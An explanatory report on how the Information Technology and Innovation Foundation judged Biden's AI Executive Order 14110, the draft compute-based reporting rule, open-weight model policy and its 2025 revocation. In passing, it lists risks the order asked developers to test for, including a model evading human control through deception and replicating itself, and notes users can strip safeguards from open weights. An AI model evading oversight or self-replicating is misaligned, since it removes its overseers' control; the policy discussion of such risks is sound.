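# ITIF's assessments of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110 and its 2025 revocation

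## The two executive orders and the think tank that judged them

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), the centerpiece of his policy on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (EO 14179), which made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy and ordered a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, commented on Biden's order, the rules that agencies drafted under it and the policy that replaced it. Most of these comments came from its Center for Data Innovation (the Center), which works on data and AI policy. They are mainly short pieces: press statements, remarks to reporters, commentaries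 and filings to federal agencies.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction by which a president sets policy for the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), an introduction for members of Congress. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Courts can decide whether those powers cover the action. The Supreme Court has held that courts cannot directly review a president's acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, but challengers can use the act to sue an agency that carries out the order.

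Biden could assign work to federal departments within the funds Congress had appropriated, but he could place duties on private companies only through existing statutes. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributed his reliance on executive power to Congress's inability to agree on legislation. It also asked how the government would enforce the order.

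A president's successor can revoke such an order with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how George W. Bush revoked a Clinton order in February 2001 and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. Only Congress can make an order's contents more durable, by enacting them into law.

### The working parts of EO 14110

The full text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. A typical provision assigns an official a task and a deadline in days. The tasks vary considerably in force, and much of the later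 argument about the order depends on which of them bound anyone outside government.

Section 4.2 came closest to regulating AI developers. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on broad data and applicable in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against misuse. Until Commerce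 set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models whose training exceeded a compute threshold, a set number of calculations.

Developers had to report their training activities and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how those weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

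The authority for all this came from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, called a Cold War-era law. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes three sets of powers under the act: priority for defense contracts, financial incentives for industry, and a set in Title VII that includes surveys of the industrial base for vulnerabilities. Commerce officials used the survey power when they drafted a standing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have amended the existing regulations on industrial-base surveys. The survey power lets the government collect information, and section 4.2 did not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

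Biden based the order's cloud computing provisions on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines and to make their foreign resellers verify account holders' identities.

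The order assigned the testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside Commerce. NIST had 270 days to write a companion for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, a companion on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming, and to launch an initiative on benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities. Biden described the purpose as "promoting consensus industry standards", so a company could ignore the guidelines without breaking any rule. Critical infrastructure was a partial exception, because Biden wanted officials to build the risk framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators, then take steps to make those guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory through regulation. The order's principles also mention "post-deployment performance monitoring", which means measuring how a system behaves once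 people use it, but the detailed instructions to NIST concentrate on guidelines, benchmarks and red-teaming.

Biden ordered a study of open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. In Section 4.6 of the order, he acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", since a user who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations, and the section imposed no restrictions in the meantime.

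A large part of the order promoted AI. Biden told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI specialists and to review the immigration routes open to them. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers, and 540 days to add at least four National AI Research Institutes to the existing 25. The Department of Energy was to set up a program that aimed to train 500 new researchers by 2025. The patent office had to issue guidance on inventions made with the help of AI, and the Small Business Administration was to direct some of its funds to small firms that develop or adopt the technology.

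The provisions on workers and civil rights mostly called for reports and guidance under existing law. The Secretary of Labor was to publish best practices for employers on job displacement, job quality and staff monitoring, and to remind employers that they must still pay workers monitored by AI for all their hours. Federal contractors were to get guidance on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring. The Attorney General was to coordinate civil rights enforcement and report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons. The housing department was to explain how fair-housing law applies to tenant screening.

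Biden had the most control over the government's own use of AI, because he was instructing his own staff. Section 10 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, 150 days to issue guidance to agencies. The guidance would require each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and to follow minimum practices wherever its use of AI affected people's rights or safety: testing for discrimination, notice to the people affected, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. The same section also encouraged agencies to use AI. It discouraged broad bans on generative AI and asked OMB to recommend ways to overcome barriers in data, budgets and staffing. OMB issued two memoranda in response, M-24-10 in March 2024 on using AI and M-24-18 in October 2024 on buying it.

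These commands did not bind some of the agencies with the most power over private business. The order's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulators, so Biden only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider using their powers. Under its closing section, the order created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

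### The reversal in January 2025

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148 (EO 14148), *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The order is mostly a list of rescinded actions, in which Biden's AI order appears between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on West Bank sanctions. In *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), Trump later said he had rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda that day. EO 14148 gave no reasons specific to AI, but it told the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

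Trump followed with EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 23 January. He told his advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security to review "immediately" all actions taken under EO 14110 and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. He gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, and gave the same three advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an AI action plan.

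EO 14148 revoked EO 14110, though some accounts credit EO 14179. The error is easy to make because Trump wrote in the first section of EO 14179 that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But its operative part contains no revocation clause and refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump confirmed that EO 14148 had revoked the order in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025. He had to notify Congress because EO 14110 had amended an older order on the cyberattack emergency. The emergency itself stayed in force.

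The deadlines have also caused confusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after the signing, describes a "180-day review" of Biden-era actions, but the order set that deadline for the action plan and gave the review no end date. The piece mainly argues that repeal in itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks in EO 14110. Two days earlier, the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) had similarly reported that, by the Biden administration's own account, agencies had met their goals except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025.

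That judgment fits one-off tasks, such as writing a report or a set of guidelines, because the finished documents still exist after the order is revoked. It fits less well for the continuing duties EO 14110 created, such as developers' reports under section 4.2. For the finished work, the review under EO 14179 mattered more than the revocation. Trump's order did not mention the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the Commerce Department's body for AI testing and guidelines. Two Biden orders from January 2025, on AI infrastructure and on cybersecurity, were still in effect when Wiley wrote.

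### ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a nonprofit, nonpartisan research institute. ITIF says it exists to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity", and it holds that public policy should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation. That is a strong presumption against new restrictions, but ITIF still wants the state to fund research and skills and to adopt new technology itself. It criticizes both those who "romanticize free markets" and anti-corporate populists. Where regulation is necessary, it wants the rules to hinder innovation as little as possible. It also counts an AI executive order from Trump's first term among its successes, saying the order reflected the Center's call for more federal support for the industry.

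The Center for Data Innovation has staff in Washington, London and Brussels. According to its *About the Center*, it promotes policies "designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". Its interest in adoption is part of ITIF's general outlook. ITIF's *Data Innovation*, which introduces this line of work, ranks adopting and using new technology above developing it as a policy goal.

ITIF names its larger donors but does not disclose how much each gave. Its *Our Supporters* list has about sixty entries for gifts of more than $10,000 in "the past fiscal year", mostly from companies and trade associations, with a handful from foundations and one from an anonymous donor. Several donors had a direct stake in EO 14110, since Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft develop large AI models and NVIDIA sells the chips used to train them. The list is undated, so it does not establish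 who was donating in October 2023 or January 2025. ITIF says that an internal code of ethics protects its editorial independence. The overlap between donors and regulated firms does not show that any donor shaped ITIF's arguments, but it is a good reason to check them against the text of the orders.

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar made most of ITIF's comments on the orders. Castro joined ITIF in 2007, after auditing federal computer security at GAO, and founded the Center. When Biden signed EO 14110, Castro was vice president of ITIF and director of the Center, according to *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023), ITIF's notice of his remarks to POLITICO. Omaar, who trained as an economist and mathematician and had worked in London as a technology and risk consultant, was the Center's senior policy analyst when she wrote its statement that day, *Executive Order on AI Steers the United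 States in the Right Direction* (2023). She later became senior policy manager and has since left; ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* now lists that post as her former one.

Atkinson was president of ITIF throughout the life of EO 14110 and for more than a year after its revocation. ITIF announced in September 2025 that Castro would succeed him (ITIF, 2025), and Castro took office on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). Newer copies of ITIF's web pages show Castro's current title beside older items, which can make him look like the president in 2025, but he was still vice president in December of that year.

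## What ITIF praised and faulted when the order was signed in October 2023

The Center for Data Innovation welcomed EO 14110 in a press statement by Hodan Omaar on the day Biden signed it. Omaar wrote that the order "sets a clear course for the United States" after much "chaotic chatter" about guardrails for AI. She called it long-awaited guidance for industry and said it advised technology companies to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, watermark AI-generated content, consider the data used in training, and include red-teaming in their tests.

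### The praise and the order's text

All four items appear in the order in some form, but Biden addressed most of the instructions to officials. The risk framework is a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. In the order, Biden told NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and OMB to extend it or draw on it, but he did not tell technology companies in general to adopt it.

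The gap is wider for watermarking, which the order defines as embedding information, usually hard to remove, in AI output so that people can check where it came from. Biden gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing tools for labeling, tracing and detecting synthetic content, and on techniques researchers might still develop. Commerce then had 180 days to write guidance on the existing tools, and OMB had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. If both had used all their time, OMB's guidance would have been due in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

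None of those steps imposed a duty on private companies. The council that writes federal procurement rules was to consider amending them in light of the guidance, and any amendments might eventually have affected firms that sell to the government. The trade publication Digiday reported that the order could not require companies to follow any particular watermarking standard.

The order gave developers no general advice on training data, but it addressed the subject in particular settings. The Defense Department was to commission a study of the security implications of using government-held biological data, especially data on pathogens, to train generative models. The head of the patent office was to recommend possible executive action on copyright, including the treatment of copyrighted works in AI training. Agencies were to assess data quality where their use of AI affected people's rights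 or safety.

Omaar's word "advising" fits red-teaming least well. Companies could ignore NIST's guidelines on how to run the tests, but section 4.2 required developers of dual-use foundation models to report the results to the government. Until NIST produced its guidance, they had to include any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use
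- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and help exploit them
- its use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- its potential to replicate itself or spread

Omaar did not mention this reporting duty, the order's main binding demand on AI developers. This may be partly because the White House did not publish the full text until Monday evening, according to Digiday, but the duty was already public that day. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a defense and security think tank, called it "one of the most consequential moves" in the order. Anyone who read only Omaar's statement would have thought the order only made recommendations to industry.

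Omaar also saw a diplomatic opportunity, as Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety. She thought many of those attending should see America as "an emerging global leader" in governing the technology. She wanted the country to use its influence to protect American consumers and businesses as other governments wrote their own AI laws. Biden stated a similar ambition in the order's principles. Michael Depp of CNAS was more cautious, writing that the United States would soon need new initiatives, agreed with other countries, to back up its claim to leadership.

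### Standards for unsolved problems

Omaar's first reservation was about implementation. She wrote that the general direction of oversight was clear but the specifics were not, so companies and regulators would have to navigate "uncharted waters". Her examples were the new standards the order sought for red-teaming, biological synthesis screening and the detection of AI-generated content. Researchers were still working on all of these and had found no simple solutions. She argued that policymakers often forget that industry has not adopted certain solutions "because those solutions don't yet exist", and concluded that the United States must keep funding research in these areas.

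Axios reported this argument the same day in *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023). ITIF also highlighted it in *White House AI EO Draws Strong Initial Reviews* (2023), a short notice of press coverage that reproduces the lines on missing solutions and research funding but none of her praise.

The argument depends on why companies had not already adopted the safeguards. A government standard could push them to act if they were holding back to save money or time. But if nobody has a reliable method, officials have little to write into a standard, and setting a deadline will not produce a method. Omaar's three examples vary in how well they fit this second explanation.

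The best example is the detection of AI-generated content. In the Washington Examiner's *Biden executive order on artificial intelligence faces enforcement obstacles*, Paul Barrett of New York University said that watermarking tools were "not yet effective for detecting AI-generated content". The newspaper added that researchers had found ways to evade watermarks and to attach fake ones to natural images. Biden's request for a report on "the potential development of further science-backed standards and techniques" implies that the order's drafters knew existing tools were inadequate. This evidence also weakens Omaar's praise for watermarking in her first paragraph. A company can watermark its output before anyone has a general detector for AI content, but the mark is of limited use if people can remove or forge it.

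As worded, her claim is too strong for red-teaming. Companies were already running such tests, and the order's interim reporting rule assumed they were. Biden also told the Energy Department to build its tools for evaluating AI models from "existing solutions where possible". But the field lacked an agreed standard for how to test and what counts as a good result.

Synthesis screening is the weakest of her examples. It means checking the requested sequence and the customer for signs of danger before making DNA or other nucleic acids to order. The White House text refers to "existing United States Government guidance" on screening, which the president's science office had 180 days to incorporate, as appropriate, into a new framework. The framework was also to recommend incentives for providers, so the drafters evidently thought some companies needed a reason to screen as well as better tools.

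Biden gave this framework more force than the watermarking guidance. Agencies that fund life-sciences research were to make it a condition of funding that recipients buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework. He also allowed for the technical problems Omaar raised. NIST was to work with industry to "develop and refine" specifications for screening, and Homeland Security was to design stress tests for suppliers' screening systems.

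Omaar argued for research funding. She did not ask Biden to drop or delay any of these standards, or say what regulators should do while the research continues.

### Adoption and its cost

Omaar's second reservation came with more praise. She wrote that too many AI proposals dwell on how the technology might go wrong and leave out policies to make it go right. She found the order's focus on adoption "encouraging" and singled out the steps on education, health care and government. Her judgment is hard to reconcile with ITIF's later charge that the order was mostly about risk.

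The health provisions partly support her reading. Biden told the Department of Health and Human Services to favor responsible AI development and use when awarding grants, including for tools that build personalized profiles of patients' immune responses. The Department of Veterans Affairs was to host two three-month AI competitions to improve veterans' care. Other health provisions addressed safety, including a program to track clinical errors caused by AI and a strategy for regulating its use in drug development.

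The education provision has less to do with adoption. The order gave the Secretary of Education a year to produce resources on "safe, responsible, and nondiscriminatory uses" of AI, including a toolkit for education leaders covering human review of AI decisions, privacy law and guardrails specific to education. Such guidance might make schools more willing to use AI, but the order set no target for how many should use it and provided no funding.

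Omaar wrote that AI adoption at scale would take "much more significant investment and detailed policy initiatives" than the order envisioned. The order's text supports her point about investment. One of its few dollar figures is up to $2 million in prize funds for business accelerators that offer AI training and technical help. Biden also asked the board of the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computer systems, to consider giving AI projects priority for at least a year. Both measures steered money within existing programs.

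Congress would have had to approve any larger investment. Omaar did not say how much adoption would cost or which programs should receive the money. Barrett said in the Washington Examiner that without new resources from Congress, it was unclear whether the government could assess how companies trained and tested their models. A week after the signing, Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* (2023) reported that funding for the order was still unresolved.

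On the government's own use of AI, Omaar advised officials to "prepare for a marathon—not a sprint", but Biden set short deadlines for hiring. Biden wanted a "national surge in AI talent" in government and gave his advisers 45 days to identify the priority areas for it. The federal personnel office had 90 days to coordinate a joint hiring effort across agencies. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, also had 90 days to write a framework for prioritizing chatbots, coding assistants and image generators in federal cloud-security approval.

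Some of the order's other measures suited a longer effort. It directed OMB to develop a method for tracking each agency's ability to adopt AI and manage its risks, and to issue yearly instructions for publishing lists of how agencies used AI. Omaar did not say whether she was criticizing the schedule or, if so, which parts of the plan she thought too hurried.

### Castro's remark and a disputed quotation

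Daniel Castro was blunter than his colleague, telling POLITICO, "There's a huge gap between goals and reality throughout the EO." ITIF's notice of the article quotes only that sentence, which names no provision, though "throughout" suggests that he had more than one part of the order in mind. Omaar's points about unsolved technical problems and thin funding would both fit that description, but the quotation does not show that Castro meant either. The two comments are compatible, since Omaar praised the order's direction and Castro doubted that the government could deliver it.

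A third remark may not have come from ITIF. According to ITIF, Robert Atkinson told the Washington Examiner that it was "great" that the White House had run a full interagency process, but that "a better way to do this would be to have Congress weigh in". The Washington Examiner article, as it stood in 2026, attributes the same words to Robert Steyer, whom it identifies as executive vice president of policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association known as ITI. Someone could easily have confused ITI with ITIF, and the newspaper may also have corrected the name after publication.

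The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Atkinson thought in October 2023, although the opinion it expresses was common at the time. Biden urged lawmakers at the signing ceremony to pass bills on privacy and protecting children, and Axios noted that any legislation "with teeth" would have to come from Congress.

### ITIF among the day's reactions

Most of the technology groups and policy organizations that commented that day welcomed the order, and many shared Omaar's caution about how it would be carried out. *White House AI EO Draws Strong Initial Reviews*, a round-up by the government technology news site MeriTalk, quoted her at length and took her remarks as a call for clearer implementation plans. It also quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, who said the order's success would "rely on its effective implementation".

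Scharre of CNAS, who supported the order, went further than Omaar and predicted that the reporting requirement and NIST's standards would ensure rigorous testing of the most powerful systems before release. James Czerniawski opposed the order, writing in Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023) that such a broad expansion of government oversight risked "hamstringing" AI's promise.

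Roll Call described a conflict between people who feared agencies would overstep their powers and people who feared the government would do too little. Omaar's criticisms put her closer to the second group, but she wanted more research and adoption, while Representative Yvette Clarke wanted Congress to write safeguards against bias and disinformation into law.

Omaar did not comment on the order's provisions on immigration, competition, workers or civil rights. These included an instruction to agencies to use their powers to stop unlawful collusion and keep dominant firms from disadvantaging competitors. The press statement was too short to cover the whole order, so the omission does not show whether ITIF approved of these provisions. Among other commentators, Czerniawski, though hostile to the order, counted its effort to admit more high-skilled workers among its "well-intended aspects",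 and Givens welcomed its attention to worker tracking and tenant screening.

The companies with most at stake belonged to groups on both sides. Axios pointed out that Meta, Google and Amazon were members of NetChoice, a trade group that attacked the order as a "red tape wish list", and of industry groups that welcomed it. ITIF's undated donor list includes Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. No one could have predicted ITIF's position from the companies' memberships alone.

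## Reporting rules, open models and safety testing: ITIF's filings of 2024

Omaar's statement on the day of the signing did not mention the order's reporting duty for AI developers. During 2024, federal agencies turned parts of the order into draft rules and guidelines and asked for public comments. The Center responded with comments by Castro on open-weight models in March, and by Omaar on guidelines on misuse in September and the reporting duty in October. Omaar also published a commentary in October calling for more testing of AI systems after their release.

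### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft of a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It kept the order's compute threshold for models, so a company would have to report any training run that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden had set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS planned to cover in a separate survey.

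Under the other trigger, anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a computing cluster would have to report it if its theoretical top speed exceeded 10^20 operations a second and the links between its machines carried more than 300 gigabits a second. Clusters this fast could train a reportable model within weeks. At exactly 10^20 operations a second, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of full speed the same run would take about 29 days.

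Every quarter, companies would notify BIS of anything they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would then send questions on the subjects listed in section 4.2, and companies would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and perhaps none, exceeded the thresholds. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. It had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models, so the rule would have replaced a one-time survey with a regular reporting requirement.

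Omaar wrote the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. She supported collecting the data, writing that "knowledge is power" and that the information would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and weaknesses. But she objected to using computing power to decide which models developers had to report. Some models that take a lot of computing power might pose little threat, she argued, while a better-designed model that used less could be far more dangerous. She asked BIS to base the reporting requirement on performance and to revise the thresholds as AI changed. She also pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, which was part of the Commerce Department like BIS, was already advising developers to judge risk by what a model can do.

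### Compute or performance

One practical advantage of compute as a reporting trigger is that developers can estimate it before training starts. BIS wanted reports of training runs up to six months ahead, when there would be no model to test. A performance threshold could not trigger those early reports unless developers predicted how well their models would perform, and Omaar did not explain how they should do this. She also did not name a test or score that would trigger reporting. She conceded that the link between a model's capability and its potential for harm "can be unclear".

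Her description of compute thresholds as "static" does not fit this rule either, because Biden had told Commerce to update the technical conditions as needed, and BIS said in its notice that it would. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule and wanted Congress to authorize it explicitly. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold".

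The rule also already took performance into account. BIS used compute to decide which companies to question, but many of its questions were about performance. The definition of a dual-use foundation model depended on how well a model performed dangerous tasks, and companies would have had to report their red teams' findings.

Later evidence nevertheless supports Omaar's warning that a compute threshold could miss capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, a kind of information AI companies usually keep secret. The disclosure appeared in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist on how companies could pace AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)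 reported that the models below 10^26 operations included some that set new performance benchmarks.

backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through feedback on its output. A commenter noted that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 might therefore have applied only to those models.

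In 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but it expected developers to reach it eventually. Some developers instead found ways to build better models with less computing power.

The hardware trigger might have closed part of this gap. Under BIS's draft rule, a company that reported a large cluster would also have been asked about its models. But BIS said elsewhere in the notice that it intended the reporting duty for models that met its technical conditions, so it is unclear whether the company would have had to describe smaller ones. A developer that rented its computing power might not have "possessed" a cluster.

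Anthropic concluded that governments should lower the compute threshold and also consider capabilities. Company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June 2026 Anthropic had recommended 10^25, a tenth of the old figure. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believed it trained its models more efficiently than its competitors. Commerce could have made the same change under section 4.2.

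Kaplan's data also show why performance is hard to use as an early trigger. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. An official who looked only at the loss would have missed the improvement. The index showed the improvement, but only once there was a finished model to test.

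Omaar was right that compute is a poor measure of risk, and the Claude figures make her case stronger than it was in 2024, but they do not show that BIS should have dropped compute as a trigger. BIS could have met most of her objection by using a low compute threshold for early notice, then performance tests to decide which models needed attention.

### Open-source projects under the rule

Omaar also asked BIS to adjust the reporting duty for open-source models. She wrote that people in several countries may build such a model together informally, and that it can be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" it. She feared the paperwork would discourage them from taking part.

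Her concern had some basis in the draft, because BIS defined a company so broadly that the term could cover universities, research centers and "any group of persons who are organized in some manner". But the compute threshold would have excluded almost everyone she described. BIS believed that every organization above its thresholds was a well-resourced technology company. A volunteer who adapted an open model on a small dataset would have used far fewer than 10^26 operations and would have had nothing to report.

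Omaar's point applies better to the questions about security. A developer that plans to publish its weights has little reason to describe how it will guard them after release, although it may want to prevent theft before then. Omaar did not say which adjustments she wanted BIS to make.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025. BIS had cited EO 14110, the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 executive order delegating powers under the act as authority for the draft. Only EO 14110 was revoked, so Commerce kept the power to survey AI companies but no longer had a presidential instruction to do so every quarter.

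### The filing on open-weight models

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a policy agency within Commerce, asked for comments in February 2024 for its report on open-weight models, which section 4.6 required. Castro (2024) replied on 27 March, in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, that the government should not restrict these models. He argued that restrictions would not reduce the risk and would slow innovation, weaken competition and hurt American companies.

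Castro's main historical argument came from encryption. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software on national security grounds. After Phil Zimmermann published a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, the government investigated him for violating the export rules, then dropped the case. Castro concluded that the controls were impractical, because criminals and hostile states could get the software anyway, and counterproductive, because they kept law-abiding people and businesses from protecting their data.

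The comparison works well after a model's release, because anyone can copy published weights across borders, as people copied Zimmermann's program, and the developer cannot recall them. It is weaker before release. A skilled programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer, but training a leading AI model takes a very large cluster. Only a few companies can do that, so a government would have a realistic chance of controlling what they publish.

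The technologies also pose different risks. Encryption mainly protects information and does harm when it hides a crime, while the order addressed the risk that AI models could help someone carry out an attack. Castro acknowledged that bad actors might misuse open models, but thought there were "almost always better ways" to deal with them than restricting the technology. As an example, he wrote that when cars helped the bank robber John Dillinger escape, the government strengthened law enforcement rather than banning cars.

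Castro judged open models by relative risk. He saw no sense in treating a language model that explains how to build a bomb differently from a search engine that can find the same instructions. He wanted NTIA to concentrate on cases where open models perform dangerous tasks much better than the alternatives.

Whether an open model adds risk depends on what it is compared with, and Castro used more than one comparison. In his bomb example, he compared a model with a search engine. Elsewhere he compared open models with closed ones, which developers run on their own machines and can fit with safeguards. If a closed model can give dangerous help but refuses to, an equally capable open model adds risk because users can remove its safeguards. Castro's comparison of performance would not show that added risk.

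He made a stronger case on foreign competition. He argued that the United States could do little to stop developers abroad from releasing open models. If American companies withdrew, China and other countries would take their place, and Washington would have less influence over how the models worked. He also listed benefits that a closed model cannot easily provide: outside researchers can test an open model for bias, and a nonprofit can adapt one to a health or education project that no company wants to take on.

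The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports parts of both positions. It put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Greater openness can help transparency and innovation, according to the report, but makes it harder to control how people modify and use the models. A restriction on American developers might gain little time if developers elsewhere kept publishing, because the lag is so short. The short lag also means that a dangerous capability in a closed model could soon appear in an open one, which nobody can withdraw.

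Castro went further than Omaar later did on compute thresholds, writing that there was "no evidence" that models above them posed new risks requiring special treatment. He preferred rules for particular high-risk uses. The Department of Transportation, for example, could regulate the safety of self-driving cars without regulating image recognition in general. That approach suits a product with an identifiable operator and a regulator, but it offers less protection against an anonymous person who uses an open model to plan a crime.

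In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Castro got the immediate result he had asked for, but NTIA did not adopt his broader view that such restrictions would be ineffective in principle.

### The guidelines on misuse

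The AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) supported the draft and linked it to the institute's obligations under Biden's order. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software trade association, called the draft a step toward voluntary best practices. The Center responded more favorably to the draft than to the reporting rule, perhaps partly because the guidelines were voluntary.

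Omaar wrote that response too. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), dated 6 September, commended the institute and recommended four changes:

- separate predictable risks, as in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots
- address systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one to the next
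- add a way to report incidents of misuse after a model's release
- adapt the guidelines to both closed and open-source models

The distinction between predictable and context-dependent risks matters most for her later argument. A developer can foresee that someone might use a drug-design model to look for poisons, and can test for that before release. It is harder to foresee what people will do with a general chatbot, so by this reasoning some of its risks are better observed after release.

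Other commenters also wanted the institute to look beyond a model's release. The think tank IAPS, commenting on the draft, recommended organizing the guidelines around a model's whole life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident.

The project continued after the order ended. NIST produced a second draft, and the Institute for Security and Technology submitted comments in March 2025, almost two months after the revocation (*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025).

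### Testing after release

In *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California*, Omaar (2024) went beyond her request for incident reports and urged government safety institutes to shift their focus to post-deployment evaluation. Institutes from several countries were about to meet in San Francisco, and California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. Omaar welcomed the veto. She thought the bill's basic flaw was that it tried to identify risky systems solely by assessing them before deployment. She argued that even the most rigorous tests could not anticipate every harm, because so much depends on how people use a model.

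She took NIST's work on facial recognition as her model. NIST had evaluated commercial algorithms since 2000, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it examined how well they identified people wearing masks. Some that did well with uncovered faces did badly with masked ones. A test designed before the pandemic would probably have missed the problem, because few people had a reason to check for it.

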